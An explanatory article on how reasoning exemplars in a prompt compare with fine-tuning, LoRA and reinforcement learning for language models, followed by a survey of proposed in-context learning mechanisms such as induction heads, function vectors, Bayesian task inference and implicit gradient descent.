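# Reasoning exemplars in the prompt as an alternative to fine-tuning

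## Exemplars, reasoning traces and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that continues text. After its developers train it on a very large body of writing, it can answer questions, translate or solve mathematics problems, depending on the text a user supplies. If it does a task badly, its developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on that task and so changing the numbers inside the model. A user can also leave the model unchanged and put a few solved problems in front of the new one. Each solved problem is an exemplar (also called a demonstration or shot). It may contain only a question and its answer, or it may also contain the written steps between them, which researchers call a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Since about 2020, researchers have asked how much of fine-tuning's benefit users can get from exemplars alone, and the answer has shifted as the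 models have changed.

### Tokens, parameters and prompts

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the answer appears one token at a time. The initial text is the prompt. The probabilities depend only on the tokens so far and the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (billions of them in large models). A language model is therefore a conditional distribution, p(next token | all tokens so far), and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

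Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and so the function p itself, whereas exemplars change only the input on which p is conditioned. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) called what a model gains from exemplars in-context learning, and classified prompts by how many exemplars they contain. A zero-shot prompt has none, only the task described in ordinary language, and a one-shot prompt has one. A few-shot prompt had as many as would fit into 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100, though most later authors use "few-shot" to mean a handful. Models now accept far longer prompts, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "many-shot" for prompts with dozens to hundreds of exemplars.

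Brown and colleagues used "learning" in a broader sense than usual, covering both picking up a new task from the exemplars and merely recognising one seen in training. They left open which of these a model does.

### One problem, three prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a word problem to show what a reasoning trace adds to an exemplar. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. The table compares the paper's two prompts with a zero-shot prompt.

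| Prompt | What comes before the cafeteria problem |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing, or a short instruction |
| Answer-only exemplar | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? The answer is 11. |
| Exemplar with its trace | The same question. Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |

After the answer-only exemplar, the model answered 27. After the exemplar with its trace, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9. The model picked up the practice of writing down intermediate results before answering. It cannot have copied the method, because the exemplar's tennis-ball problem contains no subtraction.

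### The trace as a middle term

Some notation makes this more exact. Let x be the new problem, z the trace the model writes, y its answer, and D the exemplars. D is an ordered list of triples, each with a problem, a trace and an answer; if the exemplars are answer-only, the triples shrink to pairs. Because the model writes the trace before the answer, the probability that it produces both splits in two:

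p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) p(y | x, z, D)

This is the chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about how the model works. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the same expression without D, for a model that receives only the problem. Many different traces can lead to the same answer, so the chance of a given answer is the sum over all of them:

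p(y | x, D) = Σ p(z | x, D) p(y | x, z, D), summed over every possible z

According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), going through z helps when the direct step from problem to answer is harder to model than each of the two shorter steps. In the cafeteria problem, predicting 9 directly from the three numbers is harder than predicting 3 from 23 and 20, and then 9 from 3 and 6.

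The exemplars D appear in both factors. In p(z | x, D), they affect the length of the traces the model is likely to write, the method it uses, and whether it writes in equations or words. In p(y | x, z, D), they can change the answer even when the trace stays the same. The mildest effect is on format. If every exemplar ends with "The answer is" and a number, the model tends to end that way too, which lets a grading program find the number. A less helpful effect is that the model might repeat an answer it saw in an exemplar. A rise in accuracy alone does not show which factor changed.

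Wei and colleagues ran two controls on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems with answer-only exemplars and 14.3% with exemplars that included traces. The first control put the trace after the answer in each exemplar. The prompt held the same information, but accuracy fell to 6.1%. In that order the model answers before it reasons, so z cannot influence y. The second control replaced the trace with a row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no content, and accuracy was 6.4%. For this model, at least, the benefit depended on the words of the trace that the model wrote before its answer. These accuracies are very low by present standards, and in a stronger model the benefit might be split differently among the information in the prompt, the extra tokens and the written trace.

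### From GPT-3 to "Let's think step by step"

Before 2020, the usual way to get good results on a language task was to collect thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and fine-tune on them. Brown and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, performed without fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no exemplars, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last figure matched the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. On most other benchmarks fine-tuned models stayed ahead, and problems that need several steps remained hard.

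Answer-only exemplars helped little with such problems, even in larger models. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of GSM8K with them. When Wei and colleagues wrote out the reasoning in eight exemplars by hand, PaLM's score rose to 56.9%. The best earlier result was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second trained model to rank its candidate solutions. PaLM is about three times the size of GPT-3, which favors prompting somewhat in this comparison, but eight exemplars take far less work to produce than a training set. The method did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical traces. The score of an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%.

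A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars and began the model's answer with the sentence "Let's think step by step". A second prompt then asked for the final answer, a step that exemplars make unnecessary by showing the answer format. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent, for a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. MultiArith is an easier set of arithmetic word problems.

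| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight answer-only exemplars | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight exemplars with traces | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On GSM8K, exemplars with reasoning traces beat plain zero-shot prompting by 38 points, and a single sentence with no exemplars beat it by 30. So the model could already work in steps, and the exemplars mostly prompted it to do so. They still scored higher than the sentence, by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on MultiArith, and later researchers have tried to increase this advantage by choosing and improving exemplars. The advantage is also fragile, as Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when the exemplars posed a different type of question from the test.

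### Fine-tuning in outline

In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects problems with traces and answers, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives those texts a higher probability. For each training example the quantity to minimise is

−Σ log p(token | problem, earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the trace and the answer

During fine-tuning, each token that the model found unlikely adds a large term to the training loss, and each small change to the parameters reduces the total a little. Afterwards the model writes similar traces without any in its prompt. Wei and colleagues noted that writing enough good traces for training is expensive. Developers now mostly take them from a stronger model. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes how a teacher such as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 solves the problems, collections such as s1K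 and OpenThoughts gather the traces, and a much smaller model trains on them, with traces cut off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. A user can instead put traces from the same collection into a prompt, so the two methods can be compared directly.

Reinforcement learning needs no traces to imitate. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 attempts per question from a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They rewarded correct answers and use of a required layout, but not the intermediate steps. Each attempt's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and only correctness counts, each correct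 attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and began to include checks and fresh starts, though nobody had shown it such traces. The developers trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, with alternating rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning.

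Either method can change all the parameters or only a few. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each large matrix W in the model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, as in GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, so together they hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. B and A together are called an adapter.

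Adapters can be much smaller still. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. The researchers suggest that supervised training has to absorb even the irrelevant details of the text it imitates, whereas checking an answer provides at most one bit, which is relevant. Part of the gain may come from the format of the answers, because the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K elsewhere in the paper under a different set-up. But across six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, the average still rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, compared with 55.2% when all parameters were trained. A model that improves this much from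 26 bytes must already have had most of the ability, as Kojima's result with one sentence also suggested.

### What each approach stores, and where

| Approach | What it stores | Where | What the model reads for each new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | Text, typically a few kilobytes | In the prompt, or in a collection from which software builds the prompt | The exemplars and the problem |
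| Full fine-tuning | A new value for every parameter | In a separate copy of the model | The problem |
| Low-rank adapter | The matrices B and A | In a small file beside the model, or added into W | The problem |

Fine-tuning preserves only the training traces' effect on the model's parameters, not their text. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and an adapter 35 megabytes, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions need about 35 terabytes, while one model with a hundred adapters needs about 354 gigabytes. Exemplars need almost no storage, but the model has to process them again with every problem unless the software keeps the intermediate results. Anyone can read the exemplars, and deleting them restores the original model exactly.

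### Optimised traces

A correct trace can still make a poor exemplar. Wei and colleagues had three people write traces for the same exemplars, and all three sets beat answer-only prompting. But on a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people either flip it or leave it alone, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's traces and 71.4% with another's. When the researchers tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write traces that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

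An optimised trace has been chosen, filtered or rewritten because it raises a measured score, not merely because it is correct. The eight exemplars behind PaLM's 56.9% were not optimised in this sense, since Wei and colleagues wrote them once and did not tune them. Optimising D means searching for the exemplars that give the highest average score on a set of practice problems while the parameters stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning searches over the parameters. Both searches can overfit the practice problems, so both need testing on problems that were not used in the search. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compared traces that three models had written for the same 59,000 problems, and the choice of model strongly affected how much the traces helped as context.

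### Models that reason without exemplars

In 2022, an exemplar with a trace got the model to write out steps and showed it what kind to write. Training now teaches models to write out steps without an exemplar. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) write a long trace before they answer, whether or not the prompt contains one. In the notation above, long, careful traces are already likely under p(z | x) when D is empty.

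Exemplars add less when a model has already been trained to write out its reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested recent strong models on mathematics and found that exemplars mainly brought the output into the expected format, without improving the reasoning. Exemplars can also lower a reasoning model's accuracy, and Guo and colleagues advise users of DeepSeek-R1 to leave them out. To help such a model, an exemplar has to supply something the model's own trace would lack, such as a method it would not have tried or a convention peculiar to the task.

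## How exemplars change the output of a frozen model

Exemplars change only a frozen model's input, so their effect must arise as the model processes that input. Some researchers have traced which parts of the network carry information from the exemplars to the new problem. Others have proposed that the whole network approximates Bayesian inference or gradient descent, the procedure that ordinary training uses. The strongest evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves and from tasks with one-word answers, so it applies less directly to long reasoning traces.

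### Attention

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads bring in information from other tokens. A head computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. When the head processes token i, it gives each earlier token j a weight w that grows with exp(q·k), where q belongs to i and k to j. The weights sum to one, and the head adds a weighted average of the values to token i's vector:

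output at i = Σ w(i, j) v(j), summed over the tokens j up to i

A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector of the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. The matrices that produce q, k and v are parameters, so they stay fixed in a frozen model, but the weights w depend on the prompt. Because the MLP works on one token at a time, an exemplar can influence the answer to a new problem only through attention.

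### Induction heads

The simplest proposed mechanism is copying. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that makes B more likely to come next:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about A into the vector of the token after it. B's vector now records that A came just before.
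2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query that matches keys recording "A came before". Most of its attention weight therefore falls on B, and the head copies B forward, which raises B's probability.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs two layers because a head compares only the vectors of two tokens, and without the first step B's vector would contain no information about A. In a prompt with solved problems, this circuit would be enough to reproduce a phrase such as "The answer is" at the end of a new solution.

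Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

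The case is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues did not run removal experiments on their largest models and relied on timing and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also matched by meaning. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type when it processed short labelled lines that followed a few templates. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. A head like that could connect a new problem to an exemplar that resembles it only in structure.

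Copying can also hurt prediction. In the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". The model became worse at predicting "Potter" there after its induction heads formed.

### Function vectors and task vectors

In 2023 two groups found that, for simple tasks, a single vector can reproduce much of what a set of exemplars does. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should continue with "Yellow". They ran the model twice:

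1. The first prompt contained the exemplars and a dummy query, such as "Plum →". The researchers saved the vector of the last arrow after a middle layer.
2. The second prompt contained only "Corn →". At the same layer they replaced the arrow's vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run.

The second run has no exemplars, and the saved vector contains nothing about corn, so if the model still answers "Yellow", the vector must encode the task. Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks, including translation, grammar and country capitals, with models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Inserting the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the exemplars gave, whereas the query alone gave only 10–20%. The vector could even override exemplars in the prompt. When the exemplars showed the task of giving the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalisation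 task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual heads. They shuffled the answers among the exemplars so the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, then set one head's output to its average value on intact prompts. The resulting rise in the correct answer's probability measures how much that head contributes. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they summed the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads. They added this sum, the function vector, to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracies (%) on six tasks.

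| Model and prompt | Without the function vector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no exemplars | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J, exemplars with shuffled answers | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, no exemplars | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, exemplars with shuffled answers | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten intact exemplars, so the figures measure how much of the exemplars' effect the vector reproduces. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence began with "The word" and a quoted word, GPT-J completed it with that word's opposite in 55% of cases with the antonym vector, compared with 1.5% without it.

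Task vectors form in small models too. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with simplified attention on regression problems. The task vector was a weighted sum of the exemplars, and inserting it worked about as well as giving the model one exemplar. In their analysis, one exemplar supports only a rank-one mapping, a matrix built from a single pair of vectors. Such a matrix cannot map x to y and also y to x unless y equals x or −x, so a task vector should fail on tasks that run in both directions. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-7B ten exemplars that mixed "a → A" with "B → b". With the exemplars in the prompt, the model always switched the case correctly, but with only the task vector it was right 55% of the time, close to guessing. The task vector scored above 90% on either direction alone.

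According to *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), the vector's direction stabilizes as the number of exemplars rises from 4 to 10. This fits the common experience that later exemplars of a simple task add little.

Hendel and colleagues left open whether any of this extends to arithmetic reasoning. *CoT Vectors* (2025) extracted vectors from reasoning traces and raised average scores by 2.4 points on one model and 1.1 on another. The effect depended so strongly on the layer that the average over all layers fell below the baseline. A single vector thus seems to capture much less of the effect of a reasoning trace than it does of the effect of a word pair.

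### Which heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten exemplars in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy sharply. Removing induction heads reduced it less, and some of that drop came from heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they kept those heads, removing the other induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing heads at random. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

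Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion mainly because they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that this difference does depend more on induction heads in all but the smaller models. Predicting later words in a text and performing a task shown by exemplars are at least partly separate abilities that rely on different heads. Earlier research had also focused on small models and not separated out the heads that serve both functions.

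The two kinds of head are related, however. In Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, which copy, help a model learn the more abstract function-vector heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible link, "symbolic induction heads". These continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and their outputs resemble function vectors.

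How a model acquired its layers also affects the balance between function-vector heads and induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models of up to 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One was conventional, one grew from 4 to 36 layers by copying blocks of layers, and one ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for tasks with exemplars, as Yin and Steinhardt would expect. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the conventional model did. The grown model also gained more from exemplars on the GSM8K word problems, where its lead over the conventional model reached about 7 points with eight exemplars.

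Induction heads may still have a narrower role in few-shot tasks. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that they mainly help the model recognise the set of possible answers (say, "positive" and "negative") and do little to favour the correct one. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that written instructions and exemplars work through partly different sets of heads. A rule and a set of solved cases may therefore not be interchangeable in a prompt.

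Some attention heads that respond to exemplars push the model away from the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four pairs of digits, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule such as whether the sum exceeded 7, and a fifth pair to label. Wang found "writers", heads that supported the correct label, and "cancellers", heads that suppressed it. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The models were weak at the task, and the largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, when guessing gives about 50%. In that combination, the two groups' average effects on the model's preference for the correct label were almost equal and opposite, so two large effects can produce a small net effect. One canceller also supported correct answers on an antonym task, so removing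 such heads permanently could reduce accuracy on other tasks.

### Exemplars as evidence about the task

Experiments on attention heads show where exemplars act, but don't establish what the model computes from them. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2022) proposes that the model uses exemplars as evidence about which task it faces. The paper represents training text with hidden Markov models, in which unseen states generate the visible words.

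Suppose each text the model trained on came from some task t that the text did not name. The probability of an answer y to a new problem x, given exemplars D, is then a sum over the possible tasks:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, D, t) p(t | x, D), summed over every task t

Assume that exemplars matter only because they help to identify the task. Once t is known, D adds nothing, and drops out of the first factor:

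p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) p(t | x, D)

If the exemplars are independent given the task, and the new problem alone does not favour any task, Bayes' rule gives the second factor:

p(t | x, D) ∝ p(t) × p(exemplar 1 | t) × p(exemplar 2 | t) × …

Here p(t) is the prior probability of task t, before any exemplars. The parameters determine this prior and the answers under each task, and the exemplars change only the weights in the average.

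In a prompt that pairs countries with cities, the task could be to name either the capital or the largest city. If these tasks have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each exemplar is four times as likely under the second task as under the first, then each exemplar multiplies the odds of the second task by four.

| Exemplars | Odds, second task to first | Probability of the second task |
|---|---|---|
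| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.88 |

For the United States, the more likely answer changes from Washington to New York with the second exemplar, even though each exemplar is equally strong evidence. The pair "Japan → Tokyo" would leave the odds unchanged because it fits both tasks. "Australia → Sydney" would shift them by far more than a factor of four.

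Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, used similar examples to test how much ambiguity matters in pretrained models. The task was to name the sport associated with a country. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, scored 16% with eight exemplars that could fit several rules and 56% with eight that pointed clearly to one. A 235-billion-parameter version scored 20% and 60%.

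Training a model to predict text pushes it towards this behaviour because training minimises the average loss, and the Bayesian predictor described above has the lowest possible average loss. Real training only approximates this predictor. Tong and colleagues assume the ideal version and ask how quickly exemplars overcome a misleading instruction. They prove that if any two tasks generate distinguishable data, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as βe^(−αN), where N is the number of exemplars and α and β are positive constants. They tested this on the larger Qwen model with three-digit additions in which a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign but the answers were still sums. The sign's influence on the output faded as they raised the number of exemplars towards 50. When the wrong sign varied between exemplars, a case the theorem excludes, its influence grew instead.

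The main weakness of the Bayesian account is that nobody can inspect a large model's list of tasks or their priors, so some choice of tasks and priors will fit almost any behaviour. The account also implies that a task with a prior of zero can never gain weight, but Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers that learned to continue strings from formal languages absent from their training data. A defender can answer that the models had learned a whole family of languages, but that makes "task" a very broad term.

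### When exemplars contradict training

In the Bayesian formula, exemplars compete with the prior, which represents what the model expects from training. Kapl and colleagues reproduced such a competition in small transformers. Each prompt showed eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then another image to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either read the label from the prompt or memorise it. The models got better at reading labels from the prompt early in training, then got worse as they memorised more. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every prompt, memorising was useless, and all the models learned to read the labels with nearly perfect accuracy. How much a model relies on its prompt therefore depends partly on whether it had to during training.

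Pretraining gives a model strong priors, but enough exemplars can override them. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested exemplars that contained mistakes. Forty such exemplars cut accuracy on GSM8K and on date questions by nearly half. On coin-flip problems, which have only two possible answers, 8-billion-parameter models eventually gave the reversed answers shown in the exemplars. Yang and colleagues analyzed the words in the models' output and concluded that the structure of a reasoning trace comes mainly from the exemplars and its content mainly from training.

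### Exemplars as training steps

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors on the training examples. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023) that attention can perform the same calculation on the exemplars in a prompt without changing the parameters.

Each of n exemplars is a pair of vectors x(i) and y(i), where y(i) = Wx(i) for some unknown matrix W. A learner starts with W = 0 and measures its error as the sum of |Wx(i) − y(i)|² divided by 2n. One gradient step of size η gives

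W₁ = (η/n) Σ y(i) x(i)ᵀ

and the prediction for a new x is

W₁x = (η/n) Σ y(i) (x(i)·x)

Linear attention simplifies attention by using q·k itself as the weight, without the exponential or making the weights sum to one. Its output is Σ v(i) (k(i)·q). If the parameters set each key to x(i), each value to (η/n) y(i) and the query to x, the output equals the prediction after one gradient step.

If a prompt's two exemplars map 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, the answer for 3 can be computed in two ways. With η = 0.4, the gradient step gives a slope of W₁ = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention gets the same answer without calculating the slope. It computes the weights 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, then the prediction 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

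Additional layers can perform additional steps, and small transformers trained from scratch on regression do learn algorithms of this kind. Dong and colleagues studied a more realistic layout, with x and y in separate tokens. In the solutions they derived, the first layer joins each x to its y, and the remaining layers perform a variant of gradient descent that also adjusts the inputs to converge faster.

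Researchers dispute whether large pretrained models also implement gradient descent, and a 2024 position paper by Shen, Mishra and Khashabi takes this question as its title. Tong and colleagues object that much of the theory omits ordinary attention, MLPs and training on natural text, all of which are features of pretrained models. Hendel and colleagues note that the regression studies assume a known space of parameters to search, but for language tasks it is unclear what would replace the regression weights W. Pretrained models also respond to the order of the exemplars, whereas a gradient step that sums over all the exemplars gives the same result in any order. Finally, a proof that suitable parameters would implement gradient descent does not establish that training finds them.

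Dong and colleagues offer a partial reply. In a pretrained Llama model, attention first linked the two halves of each exemplar and then gathered them at the final arrow, as in their small models. Llama-7B's task vectors also failed on the two-way tasks where the theory predicted failure, but this failure is indirect evidence because other mechanisms could produce it.

*Learning without training* (2025) replies in a different way, with an exact result that does not depend on linear attention. Consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. At the last token of the new problem, let a be the attention layer's output without exemplars and a′ its output with them. Then

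Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

The product ΔW·a equals W(a′ − a), which confirms the equation. Adding exemplars to the prompt therefore changes the MLP's output exactly as adding ΔW to its weights would. ΔW has rank one, the same as the smallest possible LoRA adapter. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token, any layer and more realistic architectures, some of which also need a change to the MLP's biases.

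The equivalence explains how a frozen model can behave as if its weights had changed, but it is not by itself evidence that the model is learning by gradient descent. The model never computes ΔW. The equation holds for any text placed before the problem, including text that makes the answer worse, so it does not imply that the change reduces any error. ΔW also differs from token to token, because a and a′ do, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every token.

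### What a reasoning trace adds

Most of these experiments concern a single token of output. A reasoning trace is longer, and the model writes it one step at a time. If z consists of K steps, the chain rule gives

p(z | x, D) = p(z₁ | x, D) × p(z₂ | x, D, z₁) × … × p(z_K | x, D, z₁, …, z_{K−1})

Each reasoning step the model writes becomes part of the context, where attention can retrieve it for later steps like any other part of the prompt. The model therefore does not have to carry every intermediate result through its layers in one pass, and the exemplars need to help with only one step at a time. This explains why Wei and colleagues found no benefit when their exemplars put the reasoning after the answer.

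Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, separated the effect of exemplars from that of training. They trained small transformers on chains of letters with numerical values, in which, for example, B's value was always one more than A's. The training texts contained only short pieces of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters, and the tests required the whole chain. Without exemplars, the models calculated each value correctly when given the right preceding steps, but almost never chose the right sequence of letters. One exemplar of a whole chain raised accuracy sharply, although no training text had contained that sequence. Further exemplars did not improve accuracy or slightly reduced it. The models calculated with rules stored in their parameters and used induction heads to copy the order of the steps from the exemplar.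 This worked only in models that had at least two layers and were trained on pieces at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain.

Tong and colleagues analyse the same division of labour mathematically. They define the loss on a prompt as the distance between the model's output and that of an ideal model, and split the task into K steps. Their result, in its informal version, is

loss ≤ Σ C_k × (worst loss on pretraining prompts for step k), summed over the steps, where C_k grows like exp(L_k²)

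L_k measures how sharply the loss can change between the test prompt and prompts from pretraining. It is large when the exemplars leave a step ambiguous, because a small change in the prompt could switch the model to a different task. Traces should help when they divide a problem into steps that the model already performs well, and when the exemplars make each step unambiguous.

The proof assumes that some transformer performs the task perfectly, that the steps are known and follow one another, and that the model always outputs its most likely token. It also treats the loss as changing gradually along a straight line from one prompt to another, which is an idealisation because prompts are sequences of separate tokens with nothing between them. Because exp(L_k²) grows so quickly, the bound may be too loose to predict how much a given trace will help.

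To test the theory, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit addition and then gave it seven-digit sums. Exemplars that reduced the problem to a six-digit sum, a one-digit sum and a multiplication by ten improved accuracy substantially. Exemplars whose steps still contained seven-digit sums did worse than exemplars with no reasoning trace, and adding more of them lowered accuracy further. The comparison was uneven, however, because the researchers had also trained the model on 500,000 examples of the successful decomposition. The result supports using familiar steps, but it does not show how well a good decomposition works without training on it.

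### Wrong, irrelevant and reordered exemplars

In their simplest forms, the accounts lead to different expectations about imperfect prompts.

| Account | Wrong answers | Irrelevant exemplars | A new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | The model copies them where the new problem resembles the exemplar | Little effect, unless the wording or pattern matches | No effect if each problem stays with its answer |
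| Function vectors | Consistent errors produce a vector for the wrong task, and random ones weaken the vector | They pull the model towards another task | Some effect, since later exemplars can weigh more |
| Bayesian inference | A few do little, but enough consistent ones make the model switch tasks | No effect if they are equally likely under every task | No effect if exemplars are independent |
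| One gradient step | Each error shifts the prediction in proportion to its size and its similarity to the new problem | No effect if x(i)·x is zero | No effect |

The experiments on wrong answers support more than one row of the table. When Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers, GPT-J still scored 39.1%, compared with 5.5% without exemplars. A learner that fitted the shuffled pairs would gain little from them, but the prompt still showed what kind of word to produce. This fits the induction-head account, because those heads seem to help recognise possible answers. The coin-flip models, by contrast, followed consistent errors once there were enough of them, as the Bayesian account predicts.

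The effect of exemplar order is a problem for both mathematical accounts, though each can accommodate it. A trained model only approximates the Bayesian average, and gradient descent depends on order if it processes the exemplars one at a time. Reasoning traces are a further problem for the gradient-descent account, because correct traces in a style familiar to the model can still lower its accuracy.

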